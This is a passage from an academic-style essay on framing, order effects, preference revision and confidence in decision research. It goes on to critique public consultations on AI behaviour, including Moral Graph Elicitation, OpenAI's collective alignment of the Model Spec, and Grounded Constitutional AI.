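The second result didn't hold up in the next study, in which 108 people read about a fruit extract designed to boost energy. The average rating changed by 13.9 points when the success rate came first and by 8.5 when the failure rate did. That difference was in the opposite direction from the earlier one, though it could be chance. Sparks and Ledgerwood wondered whether this was because the extract felt more familiar than the exercises, and ran three more studies to find out. In one, they called the extract either a "strawberry extract" or a "polyphenolic compound". They concluded that with gains, positive frames linger more than negative ones only when the thing described is unfamiliar,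 while with losses, negative frames linger more whether or not it is familiar.

Researchers usually deal with order by giving half of the sample each order and averaging the results. This may not be enough. Suppose support for a treatment is 60% among people who read only its success rate and 40% among those who read only its failure rate. After people read both, support is 45% whichever rate they read first. A researcher who looked only at the final answers would find no order effect, yet 45% is closer to the 40% produced by the failure rate alone than to the 60% produced by the success rate alone.

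This may not apply to the chatbot, because Sparks and Ledgerwood say their account covers only positive and negative descriptions, not every kind of framing. "Restricting what adults may know" does sound negative and mentions something adults would lose, but the two chatbot frames also draw attention to different people.

### When opposing frames compete

In politics, people who hear one side's frame often hear the other side's soon afterwards. Druckman (2004), in *Political Preference Formation*, studied equivalence frames under conditions more like these and found that the usual effects shrank, and often disappeared, when people also saw the opposite wording or discussed the problem with others who had read it. This is the most hopeful result for full exposure so far, and it suggests that single-frame experiments exaggerate how easily wording sways the public.

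However, this result is about groups. The difference between groups will disappear if everybody reaches a considered view after reading both wordings, but it will also disappear if half of each group follows the first wording and half follows the second.

Chong and Druckman (2007) studied emphasis frames in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*. They asked adults and students about managing urban growth and about whether to allow an extremist group to hold a rally. Some participants read a frame from one side, and others read competing frames. Chong and Druckman distinguished strong frames, which people find persuasive, from weak ones.

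Hearing competing frames changed the effects of framing but didn't eliminate them. When people heard strong frames from both sides, the effects tended to offset each other, and opinions ended up somewhere in between. A frame's strength mattered more than how often people heard it. When people heard a strong frame and a weak one, the strong one usually had more influence, and repeating the weak one did little to change that.

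Whether people endorse "protecting users" after seeing every frame depends partly on what it is compared with. A company that wanted public support for withholding could pair that frame with "making the chatbot less convenient", a weak version of the objection, and then truthfully report that most people endorsed "protecting users" after seeing both.

A defender of endorsement can fairly reply that a frame may be strong because it brings up something people care about. If thinking of the teenager moves a respondent more than thinking of the carer, perhaps the teenager's safety matters more to her. This is the main reason to expect more from full exposure with emphasis frames than with equivalence frames. But strength in these experiments means persuasiveness, and a frame can also persuade by frightening people or using a warmer verb.

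### Consistency, order and endorsement

These experiments are easy to misread because a person can be consistent across frames without being free from order effects, and vice versa. She is consistent if she chooses the same policy under both frames, so that c(P) = c(R). She is free from order effects if her answers would be the same whichever frame she read first. Someone who always repeats her first answer is consistent, but her answers depend entirely on which frame she read first. If she instead always follows the description in front of her, she is free from order effects, because she gives the same answer to "protecting users" whether it comes first or last, but she chooses different policies under the two frames.

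Neither test shows which frame she would endorse. The table sets out which of the three each study measured.

| Study | Consistency across frames | Order effects | Endorsement of a frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frisch | Measured | Not separated out | Only asked whether both versions should be treated the same way |
| LeBoeuf and Shafir | Measured | Can be estimated from the percentages | Not measured |
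| Lawson and colleagues | Measured | Measured for choices between a sure thing and a gamble | Not measured |
| Lambdin and Shaffer | Measured for groups | Can be worked out from the totals | Not measured |
| Sparks and Ledgerwood | Measured as a change in ratings | Measured | Not measured |

The results from Aczel and colleagues and from Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong are about consistency. Those from Druckman and from Chong and Druckman are about the opinions that groups hold after encountering opposing frames. A survey company that cited any of these as evidence that people can reliably endorse a frame would be claiming much more than the results show.

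Frisch came closest, because she asked people to step back from their answers and judge how the two versions ought to be treated. But she didn't ask them which of their two answers to keep, and she left the question of which version reveals a person's true preference for future research.

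## Whether people who revise are correcting themselves or complying

When researchers go a step further than Frisch and ask people to reconsider answers that conflict, many people change one, and they may be correcting a mistake. The statistician Leonard Savage saw his own revision that way. When he first considered a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais, his choices broke a principle of his own theory of choice. After thinking it over, he reversed one of them and wrote in 1954 that he had "corrected an error". A survey respondent may instead change an answer because someone has just shown her that her answers conflict, and changing one is the easiest way to look sensible.

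### Showing people where their answers conflict

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students to make 37 hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. The choices presented the same few investment plans in seven different frames. One frame showed a plan in stages, such as a 50% chance of reaching another 50% chance of a payment. Another gave only the overall odds, a 25% chance of the same payment. In one such pair, 25% of students chose a particular plan when they saw the stages and 43% when they saw the overall odds.

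Later in the session, the computer showed a student two of her conflicting choices on one screen and prompted her to judge whether the situations differed enough to justify different answers. She could endorse one of two statements, "It makes sense to have the same choice" or "It makes sense to have different choices". If she endorsed the second, the computer prompted her for a reason and left her answers unchanged. If she endorsed the first, it prompted her to say which choice better represented her preference. She could then change either choice to match the other, or say that she had changed her mind and either keep both choices or switch both.

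Students went through this procedure twice in a session, and 237 of them came back two to four weeks later to make and revise a new set of choices. Among these 237, the share of possible inconsistencies that occurred fell from 22.4% at the start of the first visit to 8.4% at the end of the second. Intransitivities, or cyclical preferences, fell from 38.1% to 5.3%.

The second fall is less impressive than it looks. When a student's choices went round in a circle, the computer invited her to number the options from best to worst or tick a box to decline. Any numbering removes the circle, even one typed at random, and students supplied one 72.9% of the time. Yet many of them did not object to circular preferences in principle. Before making any choices, they had read about a game-show winner who preferred the first of three piles of prizes to the second, the second to the third and the third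 to the first. About 54% said they could imagine feeling that way about some choices.

Revising answers doesn't automatically remove inconsistencies between frames. The researchers compared most frames with two others, so a student who makes one pair of answers match can easily create a mismatch in another. If students had revised at random, the total number of inconsistencies would not generally have fallen.

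### What the placebo rules out

The computer also asked students to reconsider some pairs of choices that already agreed, which Benjamin and colleagues call placebos. Students who took part in both visits revised 46.0% of the conflicting pairs and only 1.9% of the placebos.

This comparison rules out careless clicking and a tendency to change answers whenever a researcher asks students to look again, but it doesn't rule out compliance. A student who has no opinion about retirement plans and only wants to look reasonable will revise when the screen shows that her answers conflict and leave them alone when they match. A student correcting real mistakes would do the same.

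Students also saw hints on the screen. For conflicting pairs, they read that they had chosen one option in one question "but" the other option in another question, while for placebos they read only what they had chosen. Benjamin and colleagues concede that "but" subtly suggests a mistake and recommend "and" for future experiments. They also gave matching options the same letters in different frames, so students could have inferred that they were supposed to pick the same letters each time. They propose a tougher placebo in which two different options share a label. If students made those choices match as well, they would be following the labels. They also propose asking students whether they want to change a revised choice back to the original. A student who merely goes along with the researcher might then change it back.

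Students kept their conflicting choices more than half of the time, despite any pressure they felt from the screen to revise. Among those who kept a conflict, 57% said that the situations were different enough and 25% said that some of the options were equally good. Among those who revised, 46% said they had made a mistake when they first chose, and 38% said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both of the revisers' answers as support for the principle that the choices should match. The second is harder to interpret. A student might give it because she understands her preferences better after an hour of thinking about them, or because she was constructing them as she went along.

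Fewer than 1% of revisers said they had chosen what they thought the experimenters wanted. That is weak evidence, as Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge, since people may not notice such a motive or may not want to admit it.

The return visit helps more in telling correction from compliance. Students had inconsistencies in 11.0% of possible cases at the end of the first visit and 15.1% at the start of the second, so they kept much of the improvement. They probably weren't just remembering their answers, because those who faced different sums of money also improved. Benjamin and colleagues think students had learned to try harder to avoid inconsistencies, but students who had worked out what the researchers were checking would also try harder.

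A better test is whether students revised towards the same answers on both visits. Someone who changes her answers only to make them consistent has no particular reason to choose the same ones a few weeks later. Before revision, 68.1% of choices agreed across the two visits, compared with about 49% if students had chosen at random. After revision, 72.2% agreed. This is some evidence of correction, but four points is a small gain, and part of it could come from students simply making their answers consistent. If a student slightly prefers one plan and picks it in six frames out of seven, changing the seventh answer to match will make her two visits more alike, even if she never considers which plan is better.

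### The principle that students kept breaking

Each pair of neighbouring frames tested an axiom, a basic principle of rational choice under which a certain difference between the frames should not matter. The table shows how often the returning students broke each axiom, as a share of the times they could have broken it.

| Difference that should not matter | First visit, start | First visit, end | Second visit, start | Second visit, end |
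|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether branches that did not happen are visible | 12.9% | 5.9% | 8.3% | 3.8% |
| Whether the investor decides now or commits in advance | 12.3% | 9.1% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| Whether the plan includes the investor's own earlier choice | 13.9% | 17.2% | 11.8% | 14.2% |
| Whether she decides step by step or between whole plans | 24.1% | 14.5% | 17.7% | 11.0% |
| Whether a plan appears as a decision tree or a lottery | 22.1% | 10.1% | 14.6% | 8.1% |
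| Whether a lottery appears in stages or as overall odds | 26.1% | 10.4% | 18.3% | 8.9% |
| All six | 22.4% | 11.0% | 15.1% | 8.4% |

The third row is the exception. In one frame, students decided only what they would do at age 50 if a risky investment had risen or fallen. In the other, they first decided whether to take that risky investment or a safe one at age 35, and made the decisions about age 50 as part of the same plan. According to the axiom, which Benjamin and colleagues call Irrelevance of Counterfactual Choices, having turned down the safe investment should not affect later decisions. Some students still chose differently in the two frames, and revision did not reduce their number.

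This exception is the experiment's best evidence against simple compliance. The students saw the same kind of screen as for the other axioms, with the same "but", so a general urge to obey should have reduced these inconsistencies too. A low starting rate doesn't explain the exception, because the rates in the first two rows started slightly lower and still fell by half or more.

It is less clear that these students had a considered objection to the axiom. The obvious objection is that turning down a safe sum changes how later gains and losses feel. Benjamin and colleagues' version of this idea predicts that people who have turned down the safe investment will take more risk afterwards, but about as many students became more cautious as became bolder. Students who kept these inconsistencies were also no more likely than others to say that the situations were really different. Some of the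 inconsistencies may be a by-product of revision, since a student who changed her step-by-step plan to match her choice between whole plans could have created a new conflict with her decisions about age 50.

### Which frame's answer survived?

A student who says "It makes sense to have the same choice" endorses consistency without endorsing any particular frame. If students had regularly kept the answer from one frame, there would be good reason to think that frame shows what people want on reflection, and researchers could use it alone in future. Benjamin and colleagues looked for such a frame and found none. They had also thought that students might move towards their answers in the simpler frames, and were surprised to find no support for this.

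So even people who agree that wording should not matter may disagree about which wording to trust. In the chatbot case, a respondent might decide that her answers to "protecting users" and "restricting what adults may know" should match, then choose between withholding and providing information for reasons unrelated to the merits of either phrase. Recording her choice as an endorsement of a frame would be inaccurate.

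Some researchers have tried to avoid the choice by putting both descriptions into one question. Benjamin and colleagues describe two earlier studies, McNeil, Pauker and Tversky (1988) and Druckman (2001), in which the share choosing the risky option under a mixed description fell between the shares under the separate ones. Gaines did not find this pattern. Druckman treated the mixed answers as preferences unaffected by any particular frame, while McNeil, Pauker and Tversky said only that a mixed description may be more helpful because it draws attention to both sides. Their more cautious interpretation seems right, since neither study recorded how the same person would answer each description separately.

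### Choosing a rule, breaking it and choosing again

The students in the retirement experiment had not said they wanted to be consistent before the computer pointed out that they weren't. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people to commit themselves first. They told 110 people, mostly Ohio State University undergraduates, about rules that could choose between lotteries for them. Under one rule, if you choose A over B and B over C, you get A over C. Participants could let the rule choose or choose themselves, and they knew that any of these decisions might determine their payment.

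They then chose between actual lotteries, some of which Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked because people often break the rules when choosing between them. Finally, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had selected and their choices. They could drop the rule, change the choices, do both or do neither.

This design lets people become consistent either by dropping the rule or by changing their lottery choices. If most people change their choices, a wish for consistency can't be the whole explanation, because dropping the rule would also have removed the conflict.

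But people might also follow a rule because a researcher presented it. To check this, Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposite of each rule. The opposite of the rule above gives you C after you have chosen A over B and B over C, which is hard to defend. On average, about 85% of participants selected each sensible rule and about 10% selected each opposite one. The table shows how participants handled the conflicts. Its figures for the opposite rules add up to 99% because of rounding.

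| What participants did | Conflicts with sensible rules (468) | Conflicts with opposite rules (124) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule and kept their choices | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict | 37% | 33% |
| Did something else | 3% | 11% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many of the original choices were mistakes by the participants' own standards. The contrast between the columns supports this conclusion, because people who were merely complying should have treated both kinds of rule alike. But participants also changed their choices to fit a deliberately unappealing rule in a fifth of cases, which suggests some willingness to go along with any rule, or at least some confusion.

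The results were less encouraging when Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated part of the experiment online with 500 people. They tested only the independence axiom, which holds that if you prefer one lottery to another, mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportions should not reverse your preference. People changed their choices to fit the axiom in 31% of conflicts, and to fit its opposite in 31%. They dropped the axiom in 24% and its opposite in 22%. More people had initially selected the axiom than its opposite, but whether a conflict involved the axiom or its opposite made no detectable difference to how people resolved it. Without the opposite rule for comparison, researchers might have mistaken the first 31% for evidence that people recognise the axiom as reasonable.

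The online participants who revised in favour of the axiom were not the most reflective ones either. People with below-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether someone resists a tempting wrong answer, changed their choices in 36% of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 17%. Those with above-average scores changed their choices about as often as they dropped the axiom. Revisers also made their first click sooner, after 28 seconds compared with 41 seconds for those who dropped the axiom. They might have seen their mistake at once, or they might have found it convenient to let the rule decide. One participant wrote that the choices that broke the rule were "the ones that troubled me most to choose".

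People who leave a conflict alone are no easier to interpret. One of the sensible rules was never to take a lottery when another gives you at least as good a chance of winning more than any given amount. It was the most popular rule, yet participants who selected it and then broke it left almost half of those conflicts in place. Hardly any of them can have thought that the worse lottery had its own merits. Fatigue more likely explains at least some of these cases. In another version of the experiment, where rejecting a rule cost $1, people left 33% of conflicts alone the first time they could revise under a given rule and 65% the last time. A defender of Bermúdez should therefore be careful about treating an unresolved conflict as a reasonable decision to hold two views.

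Benjamin and colleagues raise another objection to the design. A general rule can appeal to people because it sounds logical, while the reasons for breaking it only become clear in a particular case. The opposite rules don't solve this problem, because nobody finds them attractive. A fairer test would set each sensible rule against a good argument for ignoring it.

### Arguments on both sides

Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky had tried something like this in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), using Allais's puzzle. A common version involves 100 tickets. You can take $1 million whichever ticket comes up, or a gamble in which 10 tickets pay $5 million, 89 pay $1 million and one pays nothing. Many people take the sure million. If the 89 tickets instead pay nothing under either option, the choice is between 11 tickets that pay $1 million and 10 that pay $5 million. Many of the same people then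 switch to the larger prize.

Savage's sure-thing principle forbids this switch. Within each choice, the 89 tickets pay the same whichever option you take, so they give you no reason to prefer either. Someone who switches can reply that ending up with nothing is much worse when she could have had a million for certain.

In their first experiment, Slovic and Tversky let people choose, gave them an argument for the choice they had not made, and asked them to choose again. The most common pattern was still to break the principle. *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?* reports a replication in which 147 people made choices with real consequences and also kept breaking the principle after reading the case for it.

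Nielsen and Rehbeck take the small number of revisions as a sign that demand effects may not be a major factor in decisions like these. This is fair, since an experimenter gave people a reason to change their answers and most declined. But the experimenter did not push everyone in the same direction. People who had obeyed the principle read an argument for breaking it, so nobody could easily tell which answer the researchers preferred.

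In their second experiment, people were given arguments for both answers before they chose. They also rated the arguments, and on the whole they found the one against the principle more convincing. Yet in Allais's puzzle, most of them chose as the principle requires. Benjamin and colleagues call these results puzzling. The results are also a reason for caution about using endorsement to settle a policy question, because people can find one argument more convincing and still choose against it. The respondent who endorses "protecting users" might still vote to provide the information if the researcher asked her about the policy again and showed her both descriptions. The procedure would miss this, because it records the choice she made when she saw only the "protecting users" version.

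It isn't obvious why the Cornell students were so much more willing to revise. Benjamin and colleagues credit their simpler axioms. The independence axiom is hard to grasp, and they had broken it into parts that students could judge. However, their screen left out any argument for giving different answers, and they make a similar complaint about Nielsen and Rehbeck. A student might have accepted that losing a sure million is a special kind of disappointment, but she had to think of that reason herself.

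### Defending a position one never took

A researcher who suspects compliance might ask respondents to explain their endorsements. One might expect someone who was only complying to struggle to give reasons.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested people's ability to give reasons with a trick borrowed from stage magic. They asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Some rated general principles, and others rated statements about current issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. The experimenters had lightly glued a slip of paper carrying some of the statements over the first page. When participants turned the page over, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing the same statements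 with their meaning reversed. The experimenter then asked participants to read aloud and explain three of their answers, two of which now expressed the opposite of what they had meant.

Participants failed to correct just over half of the reversals, and 69% accepted at least one. Scientific American reports that 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view on at least one statement.

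Participants missed reversals even on issues they had opinions about. Hall and colleagues left out the neutral ratings, and participants still missed 31% of the reversals when they had completely agreed or completely disagreed with a statement. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing reversals, but those who felt strongly about the particular statement were. Politically active people noticed more reversals on current issues than on general principles.

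Politeness could explain part of the result. After a participant read out a reversed statement, the experimenter summed up her supposed view with a question such as "so you do agree that...?", and some people may not have wanted to object. Hall and colleagues tried to make corrections easy by telling participants that they had no political agenda and would not judge anyone's opinions. Participants could also simply say they had misread the question. Afterwards, the researchers explained the trick and counted a reversal as corrected if the participant said that something had felt wrong, but this added very few corrections.

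Suppose our respondent endorses "protecting users" and writes a thoughtful paragraph about vulnerable teenagers. The paragraph shows that she can think of a good case for the frame, but not that reflecting on this case led her to endorse it. She might have written an equally thoughtful paragraph about carers if the researcher had handed back her form with the other frame ticked. Her reasons are still useful, because the company can learn from them which considerations people can recognise.

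Asking people for reasons may change what they want. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that people who have explained a choice they did not make sometimes prefer the option that was swapped in more strongly immediately afterwards. If this happens with frames, a respondent could click on one almost at random, explain why she chose it, and come to prefer it.

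Someone who can defend both sides need not be confused, though. On a question like surveillance, a person may care about both privacy and security, and the altered form may only have reminded her of the one she had given less weight. Lars Hall similarly told Scientific American that the result shows how open and flexible people can be. This fits Bermúdez's idea that a person can see the force of two frames, but it gives researchers little help in finding out which one she endorses.

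### Does low confidence reveal a mistake?

Researchers could instead ask people how sure they are. It seems natural to give less weight to a frame endorsed with little confidence, on the assumption that the respondent suspects she got it wrong. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, tested this assumption in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. They call a choice improvable if someone with the chooser's aims and information, who always worked out the best option, would have chosen differently.

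Participants chose between options such as $14 for certain and a 50% chance of $30. Most people preferred the certain amount even when the gamble was worth slightly more on average. Bernheim and colleagues used three methods to test whether this caution was a mistake.

As a check on understanding, participants filled in a table of the chances and payments for each option. Those who did so correctly chose the certain amount 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those who made errors, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the caution.

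Participants rated their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100. They took the safer option 43% of the time when their rating was below 50 and 78% of the time otherwise. If low confidence is a sign of error, taking the gamble is the mistake.

One test is to look for the same pattern where it is clearly wrong. Some tasks looked like gambles but involved no risk, because every ticket for an option paid the same amount. Participants had to calculate that amount to see which option was worth more. They still favoured the option that resembled the certain amount, choosing it 64% of the time when 50% would have been correct. On this evidence, the caution itself is a mistake.

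A researcher could thus reach opposite conclusions about the same behaviour by choosing a different method. A particular weakness of the third method is that many participants seem to have mistaken the riskless tasks for gambles. When Bernheim and colleagues made the absence of risk clearer, the pattern became much weaker in those tasks, but people remained just as cautious about real gambles. Their caution in the riskless tasks had therefore come from misreading them, which gives no reason to think that caution about real risks is an error. The first method is more trustworthy but misses many mistakes. In the riskless tasks, where the right answer is known, people who had filled in the table correctly made about a quarter of the wrong choices.

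To find out what low confidence means, Bernheim and colleagues asked 600 new participants to rate eight possible reasons for being less than fully confident. Four reasons, such as not having understood the options or having used a mental shortcut that might be wrong, implied that the choice could be improved. The other four did not imply this. They included thinking that there is more than one right way to weigh one's aims, finding the options almost equally good, and knowing that a gamble worth taking can still turn out badly.

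For choices involving risk, a top-rated reason implied that the participant's choice could be improved in only 22% of cases, while one that did not imply this was top-rated in 87%. The figures add up to more than 100% because participants could give several reasons the same top rating. By far the most common reason was that the chosen option was risky, which ranked first or tied for first in half of the cases. This probably explains why confidence seemed to be evidence against gambling, since people who had gambled reported being unsure whether they would win.

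A more precise question helped only a little. Bernheim and colleagues asked another 349 people how certain they were that an option was their best decision, given their preferences and the available information. With this wording, the two figures were 38% and 81%. These percentages are reliable only if participants can identify their own reasons, which the choice-blindness survey gives some reason to doubt. But if people can't say why they lack confidence, a researcher has even less basis for treating low confidence as a sign of error.

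High confidence is no better a guide, because people often hold misconceptions confidently, and Simon and colleagues' work suggests that deciding can itself make people more confident.

The meaning of low confidence also changed with the task. In the riskless tasks, where people had to calculate, the top reasons for low confidence implied that the choice could be improved in 52% of cases. Choosing which frame to endorse involves no calculation, so doubts about it may be more like doubts about a gamble, though nobody in these experiments endorsed a frame. Bernheim and colleagues suggest that researchers might do better to ask where the doubt comes from. A respondent might give her endorsement 40 out of 100 because she isn't sure what "risky medical information" includes, which is a good reason to explain the policy and ask again. But she might also give it 40 because she can still picture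 both the teenager and the carer, in which case she may have understood the question.

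## Endorsement questions in public consultations on AI

AI companies and researchers have begun to ask the public how chatbots should behave, and a few of their questions come close to asking people which framing of a problem they endorse. An early example is Moral Graph Elicitation, which Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tested on 500 Americans in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They wanted a record of people's values that developers could use to train language models, and OpenAI helped fund the work.

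### From an interview to a graph

The sample matched the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might put to ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl asks for advice about an abortion. In another, a parent asks how to deal with a 10-year-old who won't do his homework, and in the last, someone asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January used. The rest took about 15 minutes:

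1. A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 asked what ChatGPT should consider when it replies. If someone answered with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot could ask what good thing the rule protects, or ask for a story from the person's own life.
2. The chatbot condensed the answers into a "values card", which has a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to when choosing. Participants could ask for changes to their card, and 97% of them ended up with one.
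3. GPT-4 took pairs of cards and wrote short stories in which somebody moves from one value to the other. Each participant read three of these stories and answered whether the person in each had become wiser. The possible answers were yes, no and not sure.

If most voters agreed that the person had become wiser, the researchers drew an arrow, or edge, from the old value to the new one. After merging cards that meant the same thing, they had a "moral graph" of 85 values and 100 edges. Each edge applies to a particular context, such as advising someone in distress. The researchers then ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages. A value ranks highly if many edges lead to it, especially from values that rank highly themselves.

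Klingefjord and colleagues publish one interview in full, which shows how much a chatbot can contribute to an endorsement. A woman who called abortion murder received a card titled "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. She accepted it only for Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate her own. The chatbot assured her that the card would not guide conversations with all users and asked whether she was now satisfied. She said no. When it asked her to think only of her own conversations with ChatGPT, she said yes, "but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value.

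Her view hardly changed during this exchange, but the question narrowed until she could say yes to it. The chatbot's assurance is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the project, which was to combine everyone's cards into one guide for a model that many people would use. A single interview can't show how often this happened, and 95% of participants later said the merged version of their value represented them well. But anyone reading the graph would see a card about religious users in general, with no sign of her condition.

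### Did the person become wiser?

A values card, which could have a title like "Protecting users", works much like an emphasis frame because it directs attention to some considerations and away from others. Someone who says that a person became wiser by moving from one card to another is therefore ranking two ways of deciding, rather than two replies that ChatGPT might give. Such a ranking is close to the preferences among preferences that Jeffrey and Sen wrote about.

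Klingefjord and colleagues define value B as wiser than value A in a given context if someone who has learned to choose by B no longer needs A. This may be because B makes clear what was really important about A, or because B balances A against other things that matter. The idea comes partly from the philosopher Charles Taylor, who calls such a change an epistemic gain. The wisdom question is a better endorsement prompt than "Which of these descriptions do you stand behind?", which a respondent can take as a question about good writing.

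The question is still about somebody else. A respondent can agree that the person in the story became wiser without wanting to change in the same way, and without holding either value. Frankfurt's second-order volitions concern a person's own desires, so a yes is at best a judgement from which we might guess at the respondent's volition.

The bigger difficulty is how GPT-4 wrote the stories. Following its instructions, it named something that both values were "really about", then explained what the person had come to understand about the first value, and then described how the person's attention had changed. The researchers say they crafted the stories to imply a gain in wisdom, so that participants would pick up their special meaning of "wiser" without having to learn it from a definition.

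In the sample story, the narrator used to think discipline was the key to success and kept to strict routines while feeling exhausted and uninspired. A conversation with a friend about astronomy leads to hours of absorbed reading, and the narrator realises that curiosity can bring growth and achievement in a more enjoyable and sustainable way. The researchers then ask whether the narrator became wiser, but the reader has heard only from the narrator, who is sure the answer is yes.

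One could easily write the opposite story, in which the narrator chases one interest after another and finishes nothing, until a year of daily practice makes her good enough at the violin to enjoy it. Suppose that 60 out of 100 readers would call any well-told change of heart a gain in wisdom, 25 really think curiosity is the wiser value, and 15 think discipline is. The astronomy story would then win 85 votes and the violin story 75. Either story would produce an edge, and its direction would depend on which one GPT-4 happened to write.

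Klingefjord and colleagues report no test in which they showed people the same pair of values in both directions and compared the answers. The closest evidence is in *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier report on the same trial by the Meaning Alignment Institute, which ran it. In that account, participants could also say that the change was a loss of wisdom, and the researchers dropped an edge if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way. Of the 71 possible edges with enough votes to consider, they dropped only two "bidirectional" ones because people disagreed about the direction. A few pairs may have had votes both ways, but counting disagreements doesn't show how the same readers would have answered if they had seen the opposite story.

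The surprisingly low disagreement about topics like abortion advice could mean that Americans largely share an idea of wisdom once they get past slogans, which is how the researchers interpret it. It could also mean that most readers go along with a persuasive story. The graph contained only one small cycle, in which the arrows lead back to where they started, but a storyteller with consistent tastes could produce a graph that tidy even if readers approved of everything. Because PageRank passes support along from value to value, a few slanted stories could also lift a card above others that nobody had compared with it directly.

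There is some sign that participants were selective. On the parenting question, they agreed that igniting a child's curiosity was wiser than instilling discipline, but also that neither curiosity nor a healthy family environment was better than the other. If they had read a story about the second pair before deciding, they weren't approving every change they were shown, but Klingefjord and colleagues don't say whether GPT-4 wrote one.

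They do raise the general worry themselves. They list as limitations that the stories make the method susceptible to GPT-4's biases, and that more work is needed to find out how far a convincing story can sway participants. They hope to replace the invented stories with real ones from participants' chats. Real stories would be harder to dismiss as propaganda, but people who describe how they changed their minds usually think the change was for the better too.

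### What 89% of participants agreed to

The paper describes one of the trial's most impressive figures, 89%, in two different ways. According to the main text, the researchers showed participants their own value along with two neighbours from the finished graph, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise. They then asked whether the participant's value had ended up in a fair position, and 89% agreed. In an appendix, the researchers report asking people with a "less wise" value whether they endorsed the winning value ahead of their own, and in 89% of cases they did.

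These are different things to agree to. Someone who values discipline more than curiosity might think it fair that the discipline card ranks below the curiosity card, since that is how people voted, and still value discipline more. Only the appendix describes anything like a second-order judgement about a person's own values.

The appendix refers to the main text for the figure, so both passages probably describe the same question. If so, it is safer to rely on the main text, because it explains what participants saw. The 89% then shows that people accepted the outcome, which matters a good deal to a company that has to choose one set of rules for millions of users. It gives much less support to Klingefjord and colleagues' suggestion that people could check the moral reasoning of an AI system far more capable than themselves. They base this suggestion partly on the claim that participants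 "retroactively endorsed" values wiser than their own.

Progress since then has been slow. In *Wise AI*, an appeal for funds, Klingefjord proposed spending four to six months training an open model on data of this sort and having crowd workers evaluate it. The closing note says the money came from other sources and gives no results. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) have since extended the approach from AI systems to the companies, markets and governments around them. They want to replace plain rankings of preferences with "thick models of value", which also represent what people's values are and how they fit together. But they describe this work as "still mostly theoretical" and name the small number of existing implementations as one of its problems. It is therefore still unknown how people would judge a chatbot trained on the moral graph.

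### Ranking replies and choosing constitutions

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation of over 1,000 people in 19 countries about the Model Spec, the document that sets out how the company's models should behave. Each participant reviewed between five and 20 prompts on which reasonable people might disagree. For every prompt, they ranked four possible replies and explained their ranking. They also scored some ready-made criteria for a good reply and wrote their own.

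The participants ranked the replies without reading the Model Spec. OpenAI had one of its reasoning models rank the same replies by applying the Spec, and found that people agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. It concluded that they largely agree with the Spec. If the figure refers to pairs of replies, random answers would have produced 50%, so the agreement is real but well short of complete. The figure also measures agreement with a model's interpretation of the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had been trained on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the text. Some of the 80% may therefore reflect that training and not the Spec's wording.

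OpenAI's consultation collected people's first-order preferences and their reasons for them, but did not show alternative frames. In the chatbot example, a respondent might have read a message asking how much of a common medicine is dangerous, then ranked four replies that ranged from a refusal to a full answer. She would not have compared the frames "protecting users" and "restricting what adults may know", or been asked which of her inclinations should count.

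An advantage of ranking actual replies is that the results can't depend on whether one label has a warmer verb than another. But the prompt can still introduce framing, depending on whether the message comes from the carer or the teenager. OpenAI accepts that its choice of prompts shaped the feedback. It also notes that participants judged replies without having to weigh wider trade-offs, such as children's safety when they ranked replies containing erotica.

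The least certain step was turning these rankings into rules. The participants had endorsed replies, and the company inferred principles from them. Researchers and AI models proposed changes to the Spec, and the company adopted some after an internal review. It never took the final proposals back to the participants, although it says that would be the way to find out what they really thought of the proposals.

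In January 2026, researchers at Duke University did ask people about finished principles. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) introduces Grounded Constitutional AI, which uses language models to write a "constitution", or list of principles, for an AI system. The method draws on the reasons people give for preferring one reply to another and on their general statements about how AI should behave. An older method, Inverse Constitutional AI, infers principles from people's preferences alone. The researchers used each method to produce a list of ten principles, then showed both lists to 51 people in random order.

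Asked which they would personally prefer, people chose the new constitution by 41 to 10. For governing AI across the United States, they chose it by 40 to 10, with one tie. On moral grounding, 43 people rated it higher and two rated it lower.

Another 50 people rated single principles, three from each list, without seeing either list as a whole, and the new list's advantage disappeared. On a five-point scale, their average personal agreement was 4.4 with the new principles and 4.6 with the old ones, a gap that could be due to chance. Of the nine ratings, only fairness differed clearly, in favour of the old list.

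Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. That seems right, because nobody can see what a list leaves out by looking at one of its principles. One participant, for example, complained that the old list didn't cover ethical reporting. But the results also show the kind of difference between joint and separate evaluation that Hsee found with dictionaries. Factual accuracy was the reason people gave most often for their choice between the lists, but it came only tenth when others rated the 20 principles singly. Showing the lists side by side may have made accuracy important because one list mentioned it and the other didn't.

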